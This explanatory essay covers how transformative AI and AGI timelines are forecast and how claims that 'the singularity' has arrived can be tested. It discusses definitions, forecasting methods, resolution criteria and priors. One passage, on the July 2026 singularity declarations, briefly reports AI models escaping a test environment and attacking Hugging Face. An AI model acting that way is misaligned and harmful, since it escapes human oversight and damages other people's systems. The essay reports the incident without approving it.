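# Forecasting Transformative AI and Judging Singularity Claims

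## What is being predicted, and where the idea came from

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when. Forecasters base them on surveys, trend lines, mathematical models and judgement. Governments, companies and charities use them to decide how urgently to prepare. A related idea, the "technological singularity", is older and looser. Writers have used the term for at least three claims: that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, that the future can't be predicted past some point, and that technical change keeps speeding up.

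### The milestones

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns only the AI's effect, not how it works or how closely it resembles a human mind. Because this leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance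 or autonomous weapons might. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who come across the basic definition misunderstand it. It requires a change far larger than the one smartphones brought about.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most economically valuable mental work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, refers to most economically valuable work without specifying mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI from 0 to 100% on the kinds of test psychologists give people, covering ten equally weighted abilities.

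Several surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but its meaning has changed. Karnofsky quotes a version that defines it as AI that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. A later survey uses a much stricter definition, which requires unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Superintelligence is a more advanced stage, at which AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests defining it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI ability grows rapidly because AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

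A system can reach one of these milestones and still be far from the others. An AI might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances as it did in the Industrial Revolution, yet be unable to manage a hotel, argue a case in court or teach a class. It would be transformative AI, and Karnofsky gives a similar example. It would not be AGI if it also failed at most paid work, and it would certainly not be high-level machine intelligence or superintelligence. Conversely, an AI that could do nearly all mental work but cost a hundred times a human salary would be AGI under a definition that considers only ability, though almost nobody would employ it and it might barely affect the economy. Some definitions therefore include a cost limit. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel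 counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost.

Whether current AI counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that it does, because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on a human-style profile of abilities or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. AI has improved a good deal since then, and better systems will meet more of the definitions, though these will still measure different things.

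The dates also depend on which milestone is being predicted. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as laboratories to build them.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), by the mathematician's friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam described a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He was paraphrasing, and he mentioned neither thinking machines nor a date. Ulam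 also wrote that von Neumann's forecasts about the politics that led to the Second World War and about its military course were, for the most part, amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was almost immediate and extremely likely. Ulam suspected that he took too purely rational a view of history.

The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth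 century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before that condition. Although Good raised the problem of control, his abstract opens with the opinion that human survival depends on building the machine *early*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in a 1983 opinion article and gave it its best-known form ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The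 new minds would then set the pace of progress. Vinge compared the change to the arrival of humans among animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. He called it a point where "our models must be discarded". He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

In the abstract, Vinge wrote that the technological means would exist within thirty years, by 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was more specific there because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making "thirty years" claims for thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that if the forecast failed, hardware curves would level off in the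 early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up in the powerful machines that resulted.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He extends exponential trends to estimate when a given technology should become possible. The wiki of the web forum LessWrong lists several trends behind such projections, including Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

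### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people arguing about "the singularity" meant different things by it. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted their views into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, so the arrival of new technologies can be dated fairly precisely |
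| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond it is unknowable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds can build still smarter ones, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, up to physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace, while on the explosion view it would jump to the pace of machine thought.

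Chalmers divides the senses of "singularity" a little differently. His loose sense covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences, and his core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. The strictest sense is mathematical. Suppose AIs that design computers double computer speed in two years and then run on the faster computers themselves. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, then three. The doublings continue without end, but their total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so speed would become infinite after four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers argues that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before they reach physical limits.

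Each claim needs different evidence. A chart of falling computing costs supports the claim of accelerating change but doesn't show whether AI is improving AI. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is relevant to the explosion claim but doesn't by itself show that each gain produces a larger one. The event-horizon claim is difficult for forecasters because its strong form rules out the detailed descriptions of life afterwards that often accompany it.

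### The vocabulary of forecasting

A single year is a poor forecast because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A *probability distribution* spreads the chances over all possible dates. Aguilera Briones reports two points from the survey of AI researchers, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That leaves 40% for the years between and 50% for later or never. Quoting only 2047 omits the 10% chance by 2027, which matters most to some planners.

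The *median* is the date with even odds on either side, and the *mode* is the single most likely date. They differ when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 5% to 2030 and the remaining half to everything later, including never, with no later year above 5%. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2030. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note making this distinction to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of the coming years. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later.

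*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting lacks them.

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. A confident forecast therefore scores better than a cautious one when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. The average over many forecasts also rewards telling cases apart, which calibration alone does not. In a town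 where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster averages 0.21, and one who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will score lower.

A *reference class* is the group of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one to get a starting probability. Karnofsky points to two epochal transitions in the last 10,000 years or so, one of them within the last 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years imply about a 0.4% chance of another in any twenty-year span, while one in 300 years implies a 6 or 7% chance. Platt's complaint to Vinge suggests another class, past predictions of thinking machines. The early record of those predictions is poor, and the ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century was not built. Karnofsky's own estimate in 2016 was a chance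 of at least 10% within twenty years, which he based mostly on long discussions with a few AI researchers about technical progress.

### December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some heads of AI companies say that the singularity has begun. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the news site Defense One, John Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Other informed forecasts extend into the next century, partly because they are for different milestones and partly because some are based on old surveys.

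| Who | Milestone | Date | Made in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *State of AI Report* (Lee) | AGI, undefined | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Lee) | AI that can replace the human coders at an AI company | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Survey of AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 (median) | 2023 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) | 2023 |

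In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the expert panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. The panellists were estimating when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Forecasters can still disagree widely when they share a definition. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, held while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question gave median estimates of how many years it would take until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy thirteen, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch forty.

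## Rewriting a prediction so that it can be checked

The prediction "AI will soon do the work of programmers" is hard to judge because almost any later outcome is compatible with it. To check it, someone has to specify what it leaves out, and each choice can move the date by years. Forecasters call the resulting written test the *resolution criteria*.

"The work of programmers" might mean just writing code to a specification, or it might also include finding out what the customer wants and repairing the system when it fails at night. Reliability matters as much as the list of duties. If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. The less reliable system could still save a programmer hours of work, but a company that wants to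 manage without the programmer needs a much more reliable one.

The criteria should say whether the AI is compared with a typical person or with the best professionals in the field. They should also state what the AI may cost, how long it may take and whether the people it competes with may use AI themselves. They need an exact date, since "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, and they need a judge. The developer usually knows the most about a system but also has the most to gain from the judge's decision.

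A finished version might read: "By 31 December 2028, an AI system on general sale will complete 90% of a random sample of 200 paid programming jobs without human help. Each job would take an experienced programmer about a week, and the AI will cost no more than the programmer would. The customers will judge the work without knowing who did it." This covers less than the original sentence, and people can reasonably object to what it omits, but two people who disagree about it will eventually find out who was right.

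### Capability, deployment and transformation

The sample forecast requires a system on general sale. A laboratory might have such a system a year earlier, and its effects on the labour market might not appear for another decade. Sarma and colleagues separate three such events. *Capability existence* is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include the ability. *Societal transformation* is when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

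Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists tend to forecast when it will have effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Electricity is the usual precedent for a long gap. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster, because it reaches customers over the internet and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But law, regulation or strategy could keep a system inside its laboratory for some time.

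The three events need different evidence. Laboratory tests can show that a system performs particular tasks, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish the broad abilities that cause most concern. Sales and usage figures show deployment, and economic statistics show transformation. Some regulators prefer to measure the computing power used to train a system because it is easier to observe. However, systems trained with the same amount of computing power can differ greatly in ability, and a company can stay just below a limit.

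Which event matters depends on the decision. A security agency has to watch for dangerous capabilities, since a system can do harm before anyone sells it. An education ministry can usually wait for signs in the labour market. In 2024 wargames, participants' advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### A question with a written test

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict the date of "weak" AGI. The introduction describes the old goal of a machine that can reason and solve problems as generally as people do. The criteria, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, replace that goal with four tests that one system must pass. A system could pass any one of these tests without that general ability, or fail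 it despite having the ability.

| Test | How a limited system might pass | How a much better system might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | It chats fluently, and the judges have little practice in exposing machines | Its developer has trained it to say that it is an AI |
| Score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Its training data included the answers | Faulty questions hold down its score |
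| Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | It has practised on very similar questions from elsewhere | Its training data, gathered from the web, included dozens of SAT exams |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Its designers built it to be good at such games | Nobody asks it to play |

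The author tried to stop systems from passing too easily by requiring them to be "unified", so that a system can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. This excludes four separate programs behind one screen. A system that met the condition would probably be able to do many other things, but it still might not be able to hold down an office job for a week. It is harder to prevent capable systems from failing, since a system that could do most of the world's office work could be disqualified for having old exam papers in its training data.

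The judging rules add another gap. Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is that of the first public description, so a system that a company kept secret for a year would be recorded a year late.

Metaculus also has a "strong" version of the question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions, and the assembly of a model Ferrari from written instructions. An AI that could do every desk job but could not control a robot hand would fail. In late October 2025 the forecasters' median was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. Even the strong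 criteria may be too easy to meet. Traders in a very small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's author would not be comfortable calling the system that resolves the question AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable criteria inevitably narrow what is being forecast, and that this probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

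A forecaster can see these flaws because the criteria are written down, and can adjust for the fact that the date depends partly on exam papers and an old video game.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made no such commitment when he told the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Three days earlier, Elon Musk had written "We are in the Singularity" on his social network, X, in reply to a list of recent advances. *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reproduces the list. It included AI's refutation of two mathematical conjectures, each about eighty years old, and an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform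 for sharing AI models.

Neither man explained what he meant, and journalists interpreted them differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) took him to mean that AI now produced better results than people.

Altman also uses the word "singularity" inconsistently. In a 2025 blog post he wrote that humanity had already passed the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said humanity was in the singularity, and in December he said it was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, the three statements describe events in reverse order. Musk apparently used the word even more loosely. According to *Welcome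 to the Singularity*, a forum post by srmanuel (2026), he applied it on a single day in November to both superintelligence and a safety improvement in self-driving software.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of the executives who make this claim had defined the word, and that as far as he knew nobody else had even asked them to. He then tried several definitions and found that none of them fitted:

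- AI has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off. A person at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and ordinary safeguards would have stopped it.
- People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects.
- People can still see some way into the future.
- AI is not Good's ultraintelligent machine. Of ten tasks that Marcus thought an AI as good as the best humans should manage, he counted at most two that it could do.

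Marcus is right about the missing definition, whatever the executives' motives. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired, but that concerns deployment and shows little about whether AI is improving itself. His count of ten tasks also predates the autumn's mathematical results.

The best defence of the claim starts from Altman's remark in the July interview that everything is growing exponentially and no single moment looks like the tipping point. On this view, "in the singularity" describes a period, which, like the Industrial Revolution, can be real without having a first day. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) made the case from six days in November. In that time, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, released what Bauschard called a "claimed proof" of the Riemann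 hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. Bauschard urged care about several of the week's claims, but by then the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language in which computers check proofs, had certified the Riemann proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

With this defence, nothing would count against the claim that the singularity has arrived. If the change is gradual and daily life still looks normal, then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, people can treat each new capability as another sign of it. A defender can fix this by stating what should be changing and how fast. The three meanings of "singularity" then lead to three different statements.

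**Runaway self-improvement.** *In the second half of 2026, AI systems did more than half of the research at a leading AI company without human direction, and AI ability there grew faster than in the first half of the year, by more than extra computing power can explain. Independent evaluators with access to the company's records decide.*

The companies' own statements suggest that this is not yet true. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could *soon* automate nearly all AI research. In December, according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), Altman still described full self-improvement as a button that companies had yet to press, and he wanted limits on it first. Even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion put it in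 the future. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists among its factors a November post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title places the explosion in 2027. The weaker claim that AI is already speeding up research a great deal may be true.

**A horizon past which prediction fails.** *In January 2027 a forecasting site publishes 100 yes-or-no questions about technology, work and the economy at the end of 2028, with neither answer much commoner than the other. The site's combined forecasts get an average Brier score no better than 0.25, which is the score for answering "50%" every time.*

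Nobody can settle this prediction before 2029. Altman said in December that he could not make a confident prediction about that year. Yet in the same interview he predicted a much richer society and an end to the common cold. He thought that only the order of the inventions was unpredictable, while the trend seemed certain. His claim that the details are unpredictable is much more modest than Vinge's. Metaculus forecasters have had trouble, moving their median for strong AGI from September 2032 to April 2030 between March and November 2026. Such large revisions show that the forecasts are fragile, but a fragile forecast can still be more accurate than a coin toss. Good scores in 2029 wouldn't refute Vinge either if no superhuman mind existed by then, because his horizon for prediction begins when such minds appear.

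**Steadily accelerating change.** *In January 2027 specialists in mathematics, medicine, materials and energy each list 100 open problems in their field. In at least three of the four fields, researchers solve at least twice as many of them in 2028 as in 2027.*

Mathematics offers the best evidence for this, and November's results are striking, but in mathematics a computer can check an answer without waiting for an experiment. New drugs have to be tested in patients. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung drug it had designed with AI. Sanders reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, and designing drugs faster does not shorten that wait.

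The statement counts solved problems rather than economic growth because Altman expects AI to make goods so cheap that GDP may fall while life improves. If he is right, a test based on GDP could come out negative even though his prediction came true. People who disagree about such a claim need to choose the measure before they see the figures.

Judging by the evidence available in late 2026, the July declarations were most accurate as a description of accelerating progress in mathematics, but it was too early to claim that AI had begun to improve itself without people.

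### If abilities are uneven, is there a threshold at all?

Marcus also had a deeper objection that better wording alone would not answer. He wrote that intelligence is "multidimensional" and that AI has made much more progress on some dimensions than on others, so he doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment. Researchers call this uneven profile *jagged*, and Sarma and colleagues think AI may stay exceptional in some areas and poor in others. They report that, on the ten-ability scale in *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a critical weakness in long-term memory. If the abilities arrive separately, it seems arbitrary to pick one day as the arrival of AGI.

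The reply is that a definition can cover all the tasks at once. Suppose there were only five kinds of work, and AI matched people at them in 2025, 2026, 2028, 2033 and 2041. If AGI means matching people at every task, it would arrive in 2041. If it means matching them at most tasks, it would arrive in 2028. AI's uneven abilities put these dates thirteen years apart, but a forecaster can still be right or wrong about each. The definition must list the tasks, require one system that does them all at the same time, and put a number on any phrase such as "virtually all".

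Uneven abilities make "AGI" a less useful term, though not an incoherent one. Erika Johnson reports that four academics at the University of California San Diego argue that AGI is already here. Marcus replies that AI is nowhere near the best humans, but he and the academics may agree about what current systems can do. The date when AI can do "every task" also depends entirely on the last task it learns, which could be as minor as assembling a model car. Much of what people hope for or fear would happen before then. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it meets any definition of AGI. A government worried about cyberattacks is better served by a forecast of AI's ability to carry them out than by a forecast of AGI.

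## Choosing a starting probability

Once a prediction has a written test, a forecaster can estimate its probability before looking at any details of current AI. Statisticians call this starting probability a *prior*. To update the prior on evidence using Bayes's rule, the forecaster converts it to odds, then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true than if it were false.

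Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence is 100 times more likely if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. Before seeing the evidence, the first person thought the probability of AGI within ten years was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the second thought it was 0.1%, or 1 to 999. After updating on the evidence, the first is at 92% and the second is at 9%. They still disagree this much because they started with different probabilities, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

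### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis should start with a low probability. He focuses on the intelligence explosion, which he takes to require exponential or faster growth until AI is superintelligent. He applies a maxim associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. He writes that believers must therefore do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Very fast growth often slows down, as world population growth did after a famous 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

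Under Thorstad's definition the maxim is Bayes's rule in words, as *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) also observes. But the dispute is over how low the prior is, which the maxim doesn't specify. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls the maxim "dangerously poorly-defined". Ordinary evidence can sometimes establish a very improbable claim. Suppose a newspaper that misprints one lottery result in a hundred reports that ticket 482,913 has won, out of a million tickets. The prior was one in a million, but readers should now be 99% sure that the ticket won. A misprint could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it would very rarely have produced this one.

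This argument supports forecasts of AGI much less, because people who are wrong about the future of technology have often made this claim. An executive's announcement that the singularity has begun is almost no evidence if the executive would have made it either way.

A prior can also be too low. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) works through the extreme case of a researcher so sure of one answer that no finite amount of evidence could change their mind. A very strong prior needs a large body of earlier data, such as the many thousands of sunrises people have seen, and researchers at the frontier of knowledge usually lack one. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such record, because nobody has watched a species build machines as clever as itself.

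In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky argues for a much lighter burden of proof. In 2021 he estimated a better than 10% chance that AI able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technical progress would arrive by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He admits that forecasts like these first struck him as too wild, and he thinks this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain what makes it different from the vast majority of startups.

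Most of his own past hesitation came from comparing this century with all others. He put the chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors count as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

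Karnofsky replies that this century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. The first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old. He then supposes a 10% chance that people will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries. Each of those centuries would have, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. This is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he accepts that he has to justify that estimate. He adds that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that a way of reasoning can't be good if it would reliably lead them to deny that they do.

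This reply deals well with the tiniest priors, but it is less useful for forecasting the next ten years. Even if this century is unusual, AI may not be the reason, and if it is, the change could come in any of ten decades. Karnofsky himself found one objection especially strong against forecasts of 2036 or earlier, which include many of those debated in late 2026. The world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, with no sign of the acceleration that such AI would bring. He answers that growth did accelerate over the longer run of history. One model that extends this acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against relying on it as a projection.

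Thorstad and Karnofsky also discuss different claims. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that explosive growth would follow. Someone could, without contradiction, give transformative AI a prior of 20% and the singularity Thorstad doubts a prior of 1%.

### Which past cases to count

Yudkowsky describes a disagreement over priors in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A LessWrong user had dismissed the singularity by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with past jumps in economic growth and made a rather different prediction. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis".

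Starting probabilities differ widely. After n failures and no successes, a standard formula gives the next case a chance of 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as failures accumulate but never reaches zero. A thousand failed prophecies of a new world would give the next one a chance of about 0.1%. Prophecies of total destruction are an odd class because nobody would be left to record a success. Based on past jumps in economic growth, the chance of another in any ten-year span is between 0.2% and about 3%, depending on how far back the forecaster counts.

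The starting probability based on past predictions of thinking machines depends on what counts as a separate failure. Twenty failed predictions would give the next one a chance of 1 in 22. But if all twenty came from a few colleagues in one optimistic period, they are closer to a single failure, which would give a chance of 1 in 3. Karnofsky leans towards the second reading. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and notes that few experts after that seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

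Probability theory doesn't determine which reference class is right, but some reasons for choosing one are better than others. The features that the cases share should affect how soon the event happens, as the difficulty of a technical goal and the effort people put into it do. A resemblance to prophecy may help explain why people believe a forecast, but it has little bearing on what engineers can build. The forecaster also needs a list that includes the failures, and cases that resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other. Past kitchen renovations meet that standard for forecasting a new renovation, but world-changing technologies don't meet it for forecasting another such technology. The resulting number can't justify the choice of class, because a forecaster who tries several classes and keeps the one that gives the answer they like best has learned nothing from that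 answer.

Defining the reference class by whatever would be new about the case is especially misleading. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Meta question here* made this point about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Nobody has yet made a person immortal, so a class of attempts at immortality gives a chance of about 0%. But the same method gives about 0% for any technology still in development, as it would have for the aeroplane in 1902.

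A forecaster can also combine several reference classes. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, did this to forecast the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years, but not when it would arrive. One of his classes is the share of large animal species that died out soon after humans arrived. He used intuition to give some classes less weight, then combined the results with a geometric mean. Because a single zero would make that mean zero, he replaced zeros with the next most extreme value. The choice of mean also affects the result. If one class gives 0.1% and another gives 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

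### The rule of succession

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to turn such comparisons into dates. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field of AI. This person has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

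Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for sunrises. Someone who has seen the sun rise on each of N days, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a (N + 1)/(N + 2) chance of rising tomorrow. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If each year of AI research is a trial, Laplace's rule implies that the founders of the field should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month is a trial, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

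Davidson's remedy is to start with more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, the chance of success on the first trial is 1/(b + 1). Each real failure then counts as one more. After n real failures, the next trial fails with probability (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the one after that with probability (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m) as the chance that all m trials fail. The chance of success within the next m trials is therefore

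m / (b + n + m)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 yearly trials since 1956, so n = 70. For the ten years to the end of 2036, m = 10. A first-trial chance of 1/300 means b = 299, and the result is 10/379, or 2.6%. The table gives results for the values Davidson discusses.

| First-trial chance | Davidson's basis for it | AGI in 2027–2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/50 | Optimistic reading of ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | 7.8% |
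| 1/100 | Top of his preferred range | 5.6% |
| 1/130 | Upper limit, from how rarely a technology transforms work and society | 4.8% |
| 1/170 | How often mathematicians settle a notable conjecture | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | His central estimate | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of his preferred range | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | Lower limit, from the same ambitious technologies | 0.3% |

He considers all his arguments for these values weak. He thinks the ambitious technologies are the most relevant class, but the 11 he lists, with a median completion time of 75 years, are all successes, and he has to guess how far to correct for that. The conjectures have the best data, but he trusts them least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He also checks that his method doesn't predict too many transformative technologies. Research fields were trying to build about ten in 2020, and he expects fewer than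 one to arrive every 20 years, so he is wary of first-trial chances above 1/100.

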